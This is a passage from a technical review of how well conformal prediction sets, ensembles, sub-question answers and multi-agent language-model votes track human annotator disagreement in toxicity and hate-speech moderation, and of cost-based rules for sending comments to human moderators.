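The number of ghost predictions also depends on how many people rated each post. In Disentangling, the 32 annotators of each post together chose 92% of the available levels on average, so a model that picked levels at random would make a ghost prediction only 8% of the time, compared with 65% in MHS. The definition also ignores how far a prediction is from the annotators' ratings, so answering 3 when everyone chose 4 counts the same as answering 0.

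For ghost predictions, Lai and colleagues report that the scores correlate negatively with the share of annotators outside the majority, most strongly in Disentangling and only weakly in MHS. On these posts, a high score means that the model confidently contradicted the annotators, so the negative correlation need not contradict the paper's main conclusion. It suggests that the models were less confident when annotators were divided, or at least gave more probability to the levels that annotators had chosen. This gives some support for a link between the models' uncertainty and human disagreement, although it comes only from posts on which the model contradicted every annotator.

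The researchers also compared models with groups of annotators. They represented each annotator by the three quartiles of their scores and each model by the quartiles of its scores on ghost predictions. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of annotators most similar to the model. When they used the other three datasets to calculate the models' quartiles, the share was 21 to 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 28 to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

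The pattern was nearly identical for all four models, so Lai and colleagues attribute it to the models' training data. The similarity could also mean that three quartiles are too crude to tell the models apart. When the profiles came from Disentangling itself, the share for the Sub-Saharan African men ranged from 13 to 27% depending on the model.

### Labels from annotators of different gender and ethnicity

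An earlier study by largely the same researchers, *Are you sure?* (Urbinati, Lai and colleagues, 2025), used almost the same score to look for bias. They tested eight classifiers for hate speech or similar content and three general language models on two hate-speech datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity. SBIC has 44,671 posts with about three annotations each, and CREHate has 1,580 posts with about 27 each.

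For each annotation, Urbinati and colleagues computed the Brier score of the annotator's label minus that of the majority label. They call the result the conformity delta. With two labels it reduces to

p(majority label) − p(annotator's label)

The delta is always 0 when the annotator agrees with the majority, whatever the model predicts. If the annotator and the majority both call a post hateful and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 1%, the delta is still 0. Urbinati and colleagues interpret 0 as agreement between the model and the annotator, but in this example the two disagree. Only 4.9% of the labels in SBIC and 9.7% of those in CREHate differ from the majority label, so at least nine in ten deltas do not depend on the model's prediction.

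To compare groups, the researchers counted how many deltas were negative, zero and positive. They then measured how much each group's counts differed from those of all annotators, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In SBIC, the divergence was larger for non-white annotators. For HateBERT, a model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, the divergence was 0.00005 for white men, 0.0034 for non-white men and 0.0045 for non-white women. In CREHate, the divergence was usually smallest for non-white men.

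Urbinati and colleagues conclude that the models are less certain about labels from non-white people. But the share of zeros depends on how often a group's members disagree with the majority, and the model affects only how the remaining deltas divide between positive and negative. This would explain why the models' results are so similar. For non-white women in CREHate, the divergence was between 0.0015 and 0.0018 for 10 of the 11 models. The other model's five figures exactly match those of a different model on SBIC, which looks like a copying error.

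A group's size can also matter, because if one group supplies most of the labels, the overall distribution will resemble that group's own. The results may therefore reflect the annotators more than the models.

The researchers also found no significant correlation between a model's average delta and its F1 score. They take this as a sign that the delta measures something that accuracy does not. But with only 11 models, a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

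Urbinati and colleagues do not carry out full conformal prediction. The Brier score is a valid nonconformity score, but they compute no threshold from calibration data and form no sets, so there is no coverage guarantee. Using the framework also does not protect their results from changes in the data, although they suggest it does. Even ordinary conformal sets can lose coverage when the data drift.

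If the researchers had calibrated a threshold for two labels, the Brier score would have produced the same sets as the basic score, 1 − p. With two labels, a label's Brier score is (1 − p)², which ranks labels in the same order as 1 − p.

### Set size and human labels for images

The broadest direct test of set size comes from image classification. In *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Hagos and Lundström (2025) trained eight neural networks on each of four datasets and built prediction sets with the basic score, APS and RAPS. They targeted 90% coverage for ImageNet-ReaL and 95% for the other three datasets.

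For each image, they compared the set's size with the number of different labels that people had given. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw values. The ranges cover the eight networks:

| Dataset | Possible labels | Annotators per image | Images with more than one human label | Correlation, basic score | Correlation, APS and RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, small photographs | 10 | 50 | 56% | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
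| MLRSNet, views from above | 46 | 50 | 97% | −0.01 to 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| FER+, facial expressions | 7 | 9 | 70% | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.17 to 0.33 |
| ImageNet-ReaL, photographs | 1,000 | 5 | 16% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.32 to 0.36 |

The number of different labels is a poor measure of disagreement, because a 49–1 vote counts the same as a 25–25 vote. In MLRSNet and ImageNet-ReaL it may not measure disagreement at all, because several labels can be correct for the same image. One MLRSNet image, for example, has the labels "airplane", "airport", "buildings", "cars", "pavement" and "trees". For ImageNet-ReaL, annotators said which of eight suggested labels appeared in the photograph. The near-zero correlations for MLRSNet are therefore weak evidence about disputed cases.

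The other two datasets keep the votes, which allowed Hagos and Lundström to compare set size with the entropy of the annotators' labels:

| Dataset | Correlation with annotator entropy, basic score | Correlation with annotator entropy, APS and RAPS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| FER+ | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.19 to 0.37 |

The correlations for CIFAR-10H with the basic score are low partly because almost every set had one label. The networks were right about 94% of the time and the coverage target was 95%, so the average set had only 1.04 labels. If 4% of images get two labels and the rest get one, the rank correlation with human disagreement can reach only about 0.35, even if those 4% are the most disputed images. One network's sets averaged 1.006 labels, and its correlation was 0.03. Hagos and Lundström made this problem more likely by choosing the coverage target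 that gave the smallest average set relative to coverage.

Of the four datasets, FER+ is the most like toxicity data. People can reasonably read a facial expression in different ways, and each image has about nine annotators. The networks were right 83% of the time, well below the target, so the sets varied more in size. The correlations of 0.40 to 0.46 with the basic score are the highest in the study, and noise from the small panels probably lowered them somewhat. They are still much too low to identify disputed images reliably.

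In the same study, set size on FER+ had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.94 with the entropy of the network's own probabilities, but this measure of the network's uncertainty followed people's disagreement much less closely.

Poor calibration is an unlikely explanation, because the typical gap between the networks' confidence and their accuracy was only about 2 percentage points. However, that check uses one correct label per image, so a network can pass it and still be confident about an image that people disagree about. Hagos and Lundström do not report how well the networks' entropy matched the annotators' entropy, so the study can't show how much information the sets discarded.

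Hagos and Lundström also report that only about 10% of the basic sets for CIFAR-10H contained exactly the labels that people had chosen. This is hard to accept, because 44% of the images had a single human label and most sets were correct singletons, so at least a third of the sets should have matched exactly. The study's correlations do not depend on the 10% figure.

### Calibrating on the annotators' votes

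Hagos and Lundström calibrated on single labels, so their results don't show whether votes would work better. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* tests this on 1,256 galaxy images in three classes. Eight astronomers supplied new labels, and the researchers added the dataset's original labels as a ninth set. They trained a network on the majority labels and calibrated it with 100 random draws from the annotators' labels for each calibration image.

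The correlation between set size and annotator entropy was 0.30 at a coverage level of 87%. The test set had only about 157 images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.44. This is consistent with most of the CIFAR-10H and FER+ figures and gives no sign that calibrating on votes strengthens the link. A large improvement would be unlikely, because the votes change the threshold but not the network's probabilities.

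The researchers also tried a finer measure, the coverage level at which an image's prediction set grows from one label to two. Its absolute correlation with annotator entropy was 0.26, no better than set size's. If the small number of possible set sizes were the main problem, the finer measure should have done clearly better, though the small sample could hide a modest gain.

The researchers compared conformal set size with the entropy of predictions from a Bayesian neural network, which represents uncertainty about its internal weights by keeping a range of plausible values for each. The correlation was only 0.15. They argue that conformal sets reflect ambiguity in the labels that the Bayesian network misses, but the comparison does not establish this because they do not report how closely the network's entropy followed the annotators' entropy.

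Several annotators tended to give unclear images the same class, which made doubtful images look unanimous and may also have weakened the measured link. A moderation team with a rule to leave doubtful comments up would create the same problem. Its members would agree on the decision without being sure about the comment, so a two-label set would count as a false alarm.

### People's accuracy on comments with larger sets

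Set size may follow how difficult people find a comment more closely than how much they disagree about it. In the GoEmotions experiment from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, participants identified the emotion in Reddit comments from ten options, such as "gratitude", "annoyance" and "neutral". One group of 50 people worked without help, another saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets. Each person judged 50 comments and received a bonus for correct answers.

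Participants were less accurate on comments for which the model produced larger conformal sets. This was also true in the group that saw no sets, so seeing the sets did not cause the decline. All groups also took longer over these comments. Many of the same comments were evidently hard for both the model and the participants.

The average set size affected how much the sets helped:

| What participants saw | Average number of labels | Participants' accuracy |
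|---|---|---|
| Three likeliest labels | 3 | 55.4% |
| Conformal sets, larger version | 2.77 | 56.9% |
| Conformal sets, standard version | 2.49 | 59.1% |

Participants did about equally well on sets of the same size in both conformal versions. The standard version helped more because it produced more singletons, and people were most accurate on those.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the dataset's label, so it can be low even when participants agree with one another. The experiment also could not have measured disagreement well, because each group gave only about 2.4 answers per comment. The researchers removed comments with more than one emotion label, which probably excluded many that people could reasonably read in several ways.

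On its own, the model matched the dataset's label 67.2% of the time, more often than participants did with its prediction sets. It was trained on other GoEmotions annotations, so its predictions may reflect the annotators' conventions, such as where they drew the line between approval and admiration. A new reader who draws that line elsewhere would be marked wrong.

### What changes when there are only two labels

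Set size also depends on the classifier's probabilities in toxicity classification. High accuracy on unfiltered comments leaves few two-label sets, which is the same problem as with CIFAR-10H.

The correlations themselves do not transfer directly, because a set can have up to seven labels in FER+ but only two in toxicity classification. The effect of this difference can be estimated for an ideal case. If set size ranked cases perfectly by disagreement and all k sizes were equally common, its rank correlation with disagreement would be

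√(1 − 1/k²)

This gives 0.99 for seven sizes and 0.87 for two, the same ceiling as before. Having only two sizes therefore lowers the ceiling relatively little if both are common. Hagos and Lundström found a small effect in the same direction. Their correlations were lower when they included only sets with at most two labels, and rose slightly as they added larger sets.

Counting the different labels people gave would work badly for toxicity, because the count would only distinguish unanimous panels from split ones. If 95% of people consider a comment non-toxic, a panel of four would be unanimous about 81% of the time, but a panel of 50 only about 8%. With large panels, almost every comment would count as disputed. The toxic fraction avoids this problem because it measures the size of the minority.

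The benefit to people in the GoEmotions experiment may not carry over either. A set with two of ten emotions rules out eight answers, but a set with both "toxic" and "non-toxic" rules out none, so a moderator learns from it only that the classifier is unsure.

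## Do other signals find disputed comments better, and which should send a comment to a person?

Several signals find disputed comments better than two-label sets do, especially when the model was trained on annotators' votes. But a disputed comment doesn't always need to go to a moderator, because people can disagree about a comment that could be decided automatically with little harm.

### Better uncertainty estimates from majority labels

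Two-label sets might follow disagreement poorly simply because a single network's probabilities are overconfident. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested three standard remedies that need only majority labels:

- A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, here five, that start from different random values.
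- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network, repeats the prediction and averages the results.
- Label smoothing trains the network on softened labels, such as 0.95 instead of 1.

The texts were Reddit comments labelled by emotion, film reviews labelled positive or negative, and posts from the social network Gab labelled hateful or not. Alies and colleagues correlated the entropy of the predicted probabilities with the entropy of the annotators' labels, averaging over three language models:

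| Training | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no remedy | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.135 | 0.046 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.216 | 0.167 | 0.084 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.073 |
| Annotators' vote shares | 0.375 | 0.290 | 0.375 |

The Gab posts had about three annotators each, so most votes were either unanimous or 2–1. This coarse measure of disagreement lowers every correlation in the last column, but it can't explain the low figures for the three remedies, because training on vote shares reached 0.375 on the same posts. An ensemble averages out differences between individual networks, but all its networks learn from labels that leave out the minority votes.

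Label smoothing softens every training label equally, whether the vote was unanimous or 2–1. On the two binary tasks, it brought the predicted probabilities closer to the vote shares than ensembles or dropout did, but its correlations were lower. A model can match the vote shares better on average by being less confident about every text, without identifying which texts people dispute.

Alies and colleagues also tested whether correlations of this size are useful in practice. They flagged the 40% of texts with the most uncertain predictions and checked whether the annotators had disagreed about them. Random flags misclassified 51% of texts, compared with 44% for a single network, 41% for the ensemble and 37% for training on vote shares. On the film reviews, the ensemble was wrong 40% of the time, compared with 43% for calling every text undisputed.

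Language models can also learn to state how divided people are. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models to give a label, an explanation and a confidence value, and rewarded them when the confidence value matched the vote share. On offensive posts with five annotators each, the correlation between the models' probabilities and the vote shares rose from 0.50–0.58 before training to 0.72–0.75 after.

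These correlations aren't comparable with those of Alies and colleagues, because a model can do well on this measure just by telling offensive posts from harmless ones. Toxic shares of 0.2 and 0.8 are far apart but have the same disagreement score. The average gap between the predicted and actual shares is more informative, and it was 0.16 to 0.17 after this training, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 after ordinary training on majority labels. One vote out of five changes the share by 0.2, so the improvement is smaller than the effect of a single vote.

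### Confidence and sub-questions on Civil Comments

The overconfident commercial model that Yadav tested, anonymised as "System One", scored 142,658 comments from Civil Comments. It answers yes/no questions, and one call with ten questions cost about $0.000025. One question was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered the dataset's specific kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and the other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

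Yadav compared two signals. The first, the model's own uncertainty, was how close its toxic probability was to 0.5. The second, the sub-question spread, was the average binary entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity. This average is high when several answers are near 0.5, so despite its name it measures how undecided the answers are, not how much they differ from one another.

The disputed comments were the quarter whose votes had the highest entropy. Yadav measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen disputed comment than for a randomly chosen other comment. Closeness to 0.5 had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance, and the sub-question spread had an AUROC of 0.75.

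When both labels share one threshold, a comment gets a two-label set if the model's score is close enough to 0.5. The result for closeness to 0.5 therefore applies to two-label sets too. AUROC summarises all possible cut-offs, so averaged over them, two-label sets from this model would find disputed comments no better than chance.

The classifier that Villate-Castillo and colleagues trained did somewhat better. It gave two-label sets to 43% of disputed comments and 24% of the others. Using a two-label set as a yes/no flag for dispute therefore gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.43 − 0.24) / 2, or about 0.60. The comparison is rough because the two studies define "disputed" differently and use different samples.

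System One's distorted probability scale may explain part of its failure. Yadav reports that a raw probability of 0.5 corresponded to a toxic fraction of about 0.24, so about a quarter of raters, not half, called the comments closest to 0.5 toxic. Recalibrating the probabilities might make closeness to 0.5 a better sign of disagreement, but Yadav does not report testing this. A single conformal threshold cannot correct the scale, because its two-label band is always centred on a raw probability of 0.5.

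On a smaller set of 435 comments, Yadav compared System One with other models:

| Model | AUROC, closeness to 0.5 | AUROC, sub-question spread |
|---|---|---|
| System One | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 0.748 | 0.681 |
| Detoxify, trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.645 | 0.605 |
| Detoxify, trained on Civil Comments | 0.773 | 0.741 |
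| HateBERT, trained on Civil Comments | 0.700 | – |

The sub-questions helped the two general models but not the specialised classifiers, whose own probabilities already followed disagreement better. Of these classifiers, Perspective, HateBERT and one version of Detoxify had an advantage because they had trained on Civil Comments and may have seen these comments before. However, a simple word-based classifier that had learned only from majority labels also reached 0.70 on the full data, and Yadav tested it only on comments left out of its training.

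Two-label sets from a classifier trained on the right data should therefore carry some information about disagreement, as the correlation of 0.277 in the earlier study also suggests.

The advantage of the sub-questions depends heavily on the sample. For System One it was 0.29 on the full data but 0.045 on the 435 comments. It also depends on which questions are asked. The three about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of 0.52. Every set of three questions about kinds of toxicity did better, averaging 0.72, so the number of questions can't explain the difference.

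On 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset with individual annotators' ratings, the sub-question spread also fell to 0.52. Yadav's explanation is that questions about the kinds of toxicity in Civil Comments don't match what people disagree about when they judge hate speech. This is plausible, but Yadav did not test it by writing new questions for Measuring Hate Speech.

### Disagreement among model agents

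Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success on Measuring Hate Speech by asking five agents to judge each comment. All five used the language model GPT-5.4-Nano, but with different instructions. For example, one focused on preventing harm and another on protecting free expression. Each decided whether to keep or remove the comment and wrote a justification.

The researchers converted the justifications into lists of numbers to measure how similar they were. They then sorted 1,000 comments by whether at least four agents agreed and whether the justifications were similar. They measured human disagreement as the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings, scaled from 0 to 1.

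| Agents' decisions | Justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 agree | different | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| 3–2 split | different | 635 | 0.73 |
| 3–2 split | similar | 127 | 0.81 |

The signal that combines decisions and justifications correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, compared with 0.34 for the entropy of the agents' votes and 0.26 for a single agent's stated confidence. The combined signal detected the most disputed quarter of comments with an AUROC of 0.72.

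The result depended on instructing the five agents to take different points of view. When all five had the same instructions, the F1 score for finding highly disputed comments fell from 0.59 to 0.50, and the combined signal was no better than the dissimilarity of the justifications alone.

It is less certain that combining the two kinds of information helps. Dissimilarity of the justifications alone had a correlation of 0.38, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the combined signal (0.36 to 0.46), and the study reports no test of the difference.

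Wawer and Chudziak think there may be a conflict of values when the agents reason similarly but decide differently, but those comments were only slightly more disputed than the other 3–2 splits. Wawer and Chudziak also suggest automating decisions when the agents agree for similar reasons. Yet people disagreed more about those comments than about ones where the agents agreed for different reasons, although there were only 41 of them.

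The agents split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so a site that sent every split to a person would decide fewer than a quarter of them automatically. It would also need five model calls per comment.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly found that different language models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders.

### Comparing a classifier with an estimated crowd

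An earlier method, *Crowd-Calibrator*, declines to label a text when a classifier's probabilities are far from the estimated views of a crowd. For hate speech, the researchers trained a small network to imitate each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 texts. They combined these networks' predictions to estimate how people would vote on a new text, then compared that estimate with the probabilities of a classifier trained on majority labels.

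If the classifier gives "hate" a probability of 0.95 and the estimated probability from the crowd is 0.55, the distance is 0.40, and the system may abstain. But distance alone would miss some disputed texts. For example, if both values are 0.55, the distance is zero, although people are almost evenly split. The researchers therefore added the entropy of the classifier's prediction to the distance.

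They scored each method by the area under a curve that shows accuracy as the system labels more or fewer texts. On familiar data, the best version of this method scored 0.929, and abstaining by the classifier's confidence scored 0.930. On three unfamiliar datasets, the crowd method did better:

| Dataset | Classifier's confidence | Crowd method |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Founta | 0.770 | 0.791 |
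| HateCheck | 0.570 | 0.726 |

For each unfamiliar dataset, the researchers report results from the group of imitated annotators that worked best, so these gains may be optimistic. Accuracy here also means agreement with the dataset's label. The results suggest that estimates of human views can help a system avoid errors on new data, but the results do not measure how many disputed texts the system finds.

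### Two reasons for human review

A site may want a person to review a comment because people disagree about it. A moderator can read the conversation, apply the site's policy or consult someone from the group the comment is about. But review may not reveal a correct answer that the classifier missed. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that for the disputed posts in HateXplain, "the label was never reliable on these inputs".

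The other reason is that the automatic decision is likely to be wrong or costly. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this case. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia comments, tested them on both Wikipedia and Civil Comments, and simulated a moderator who could review only a fixed share of comments. If that share is r, then

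accuracy with review = classifier accuracy + r × (share of reviewed comments that the classifier got wrong)

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and a moderator reviews 10% of comments. If the classifier was wrong about 40% of the reviewed comments, correcting them raises overall accuracy to 94%. Kivlichan and colleagues call this 40% the review efficiency, and MURE is the same measure applied to two-label sets.

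They compared reviewing the comments with the highest toxic probability, p, against reviewing those with the highest p(1 − p). Ranking by p(1 − p) gives the same order as ranking by closeness to 0.5, so a cut-off on it is equivalent to the rule for two-label sets. On the Wikipedia comments, reviewing by p(1 − p) improved the combined system more than any change of classifier did. On Civil Comments, reviewing the most toxic comments caught more errors once a large enough share of comments was reviewed, probably because the classifiers made more false alarms than misses.

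The simulation assumes that the moderator always gives the dataset's label, which it treats as correct. This assumption is doubtful for disputed comments. If raters split 6–4 on a comment, a moderator who judged like a randomly chosen rater would contradict the majority label 40% of the time.

### When an automatic decision is costly

Yadav separates disagreement from cost with a simple loss function. If f is the toxic fraction, the cost of each action is:

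- leave the comment up: 5f
- remove it: 1 − f
- send it to a person: 0.5

Leaving a toxic comment up therefore costs five times as much as removing a harmless one. The table shows when review saves money, assuming the site knows f and takes the cheaper automatic action when a person doesn't review the comment.

| Toxic fraction | Disagreement score | Cost of leaving | Cost of removing | Saving from review |
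|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Review reduces expected loss only when the toxic fraction is between 0.10 and 0.50. The reduction is largest at 1/6, where leaving and removing a comment have the same expected loss, even though five out of six people agree about such a comment. Reviewing an evenly split comment doesn't reduce the loss, because removing it has no higher expected loss than asking a person. Comments with toxic fractions of 0.30 and 0.70 have the same disagreement score, but only the first is worth reviewing.

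Disagreement and loss rank comments differently here because the two errors have different losses. If both errors had a loss of 1, the better automatic action would have a loss equal to the smaller of f and 1 − f, which is half the disagreement score. The most disputed comments would then also have the highest loss when decided automatically.

To compare signals, Yadav ranked the comments by each one, varied how many went to a person and calculated the area under the resulting cost curve. Lower values are better:

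| Ranking for review | Area under the cost curve |
|---|---|
| Ideal ranking | 0.417 |
| System One's closeness to 0.5 | 0.504 |
| Sub-question spread | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.546 |
| Closeness to 0.5 after recalibration | 0.554 |

The signals rank in the reverse order when judged by how much they reduce cost. Closeness to 0.5 was no better than chance at finding disputes but clearly better than random at reducing cost. Yadav describes it as close to the ideal ranking, though it achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random. The sub-question spread, which found disputes well, barely reduced cost.

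Yadav attributes the success of ranking by closeness to 0.5 to miscalibration. System One's raw probability of 0.5 corresponded to a toxic fraction of about 0.24, fairly near 1/6, where automatic decisions have a high expected loss. Its most uncertain predictions therefore happened to fall on comments that were risky to decide automatically. After recalibration, the comments closest to 0.5 were those that about half of people would call toxic, and the ranking became slightly worse than random.

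Recalibrated probabilities are still useful if comments are ranked by expected loss. If p is the recalibrated probability that a comment is toxic, the expected loss from the better automatic action is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p. Ranking by this loss gave an area of 0.505, almost the same as the raw probabilities had achieved by coincidence. Yadav recommends this ranking to sites with calibrated probabilities because it doesn't depend on how a particular model is miscalibrated.

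Yadav also tried 15 combinations of penalties. Raw closeness to 0.5 did better than the sub-question spread in all 12 where the penalty for leaving a toxic comment up was at least three times the penalty for removing a harmless one. The spread did better in the other three, where the penalty was twice as large. Yadav applies these penalties using the toxic fraction as the probability that a comment is toxic. A site with its own written policy would instead need the probability that the comment breaks that policy.

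### Which reason a two-label set serves

A two-label set is better for catching likely classifier errors than for finding disagreement, and it gives both kinds of error equal weight. The next table uses Yadav's costs and a threshold of 0.70, and assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

| Toxic probability | Prediction set | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | non-toxic | leave up |
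| 0.10 to 0.30 | non-toxic | review |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | both labels | review |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | both labels | remove |
| above 0.70 | toxic | remove |

A site that reviewed only comments with two-label sets would leave up a comment with a toxic probability of 0.20, at an expected cost of 1, although review would cost 0.5. It would also review a comment with a toxic probability of 0.60, although removing it without review would have an expected cost of 0.4. Changing α would not move the centre of the two-label band to the probability at which review saves the most.

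Separate thresholds for the two classes can move the band towards lower probabilities when toxic comments are rare. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested this on 15 datasets on subjects such as fraud, disease and equipment failure. They set a penalty of 10 for missing a rare case and 1 for a false alarm, and sent a case to a person unless its prediction set contained exactly one label.

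| Rule | Cases sent to a person | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off chosen to reduce cost, no review | 0% | 0.340 |
| Conformal sets, one threshold | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Conformal sets, one threshold per class | 38.3% | 0.143 |

The averages apparently leave out the cost of review. Reviewing 38.3% of cases at 0.5 each would cost 0.19, more than the total given for class-specific thresholds. Adding it raises that total to about 0.335, almost the same as the cost-based cut-off without review. Class-specific sets would therefore cost less than the cut-off only if a review cost less than about half as much as a false alarm. Sets with a single threshold did worse than the cut-off even with free review.

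The paper also gives a cost of 0.510 for the cut-off without review in a comparison where each review costs 0.5. The cost of a review should not affect a rule that never uses review, so the size of any saving is uncertain.

All these rules can miss the model's high-confidence errors. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model's raw confidence flagged only 15 of 898 instances for review and missed most of its errors. A separate classifier did substantially better using other information from the same model call, such as signs of escalation and subtle criticism in the conversation.

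*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) also trains a separate model to predict whether a moderation decision is correct. This model uses the language model's answer probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it found the case inconclusive. A comment goes to a person if the predicted chance of a correct decision is below a cut-off chosen to minimise cost.

In their experiments, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, so reviewing a comment should be worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 64%. But their printed cost formula adds the cost of an error for each one missed and subtracts the same amount for each one caught. This counts the benefit of catching an error twice and halves the break-even point to 32%, so a site that used the formula would send too many comments to review.

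Bachar and colleagues also have the language model indicate why a case is inconclusive, which a two-label set does not show. If evidence is missing, such as part of a transcript, the case goes to a senior reviewer. If the policy does not cover the case, the case can lead to a change in the guidelines.

The number of comments moderators can review also changes over time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) argues that fixed thresholds are inefficient because they ignore changes in traffic and in reviewers' capacity. A fixed q̂ has the same problem, since twice as many similar comments produce about twice as many two-label sets. A site can instead rank comments by the expected benefit of review and send moderators as many as they have time for.
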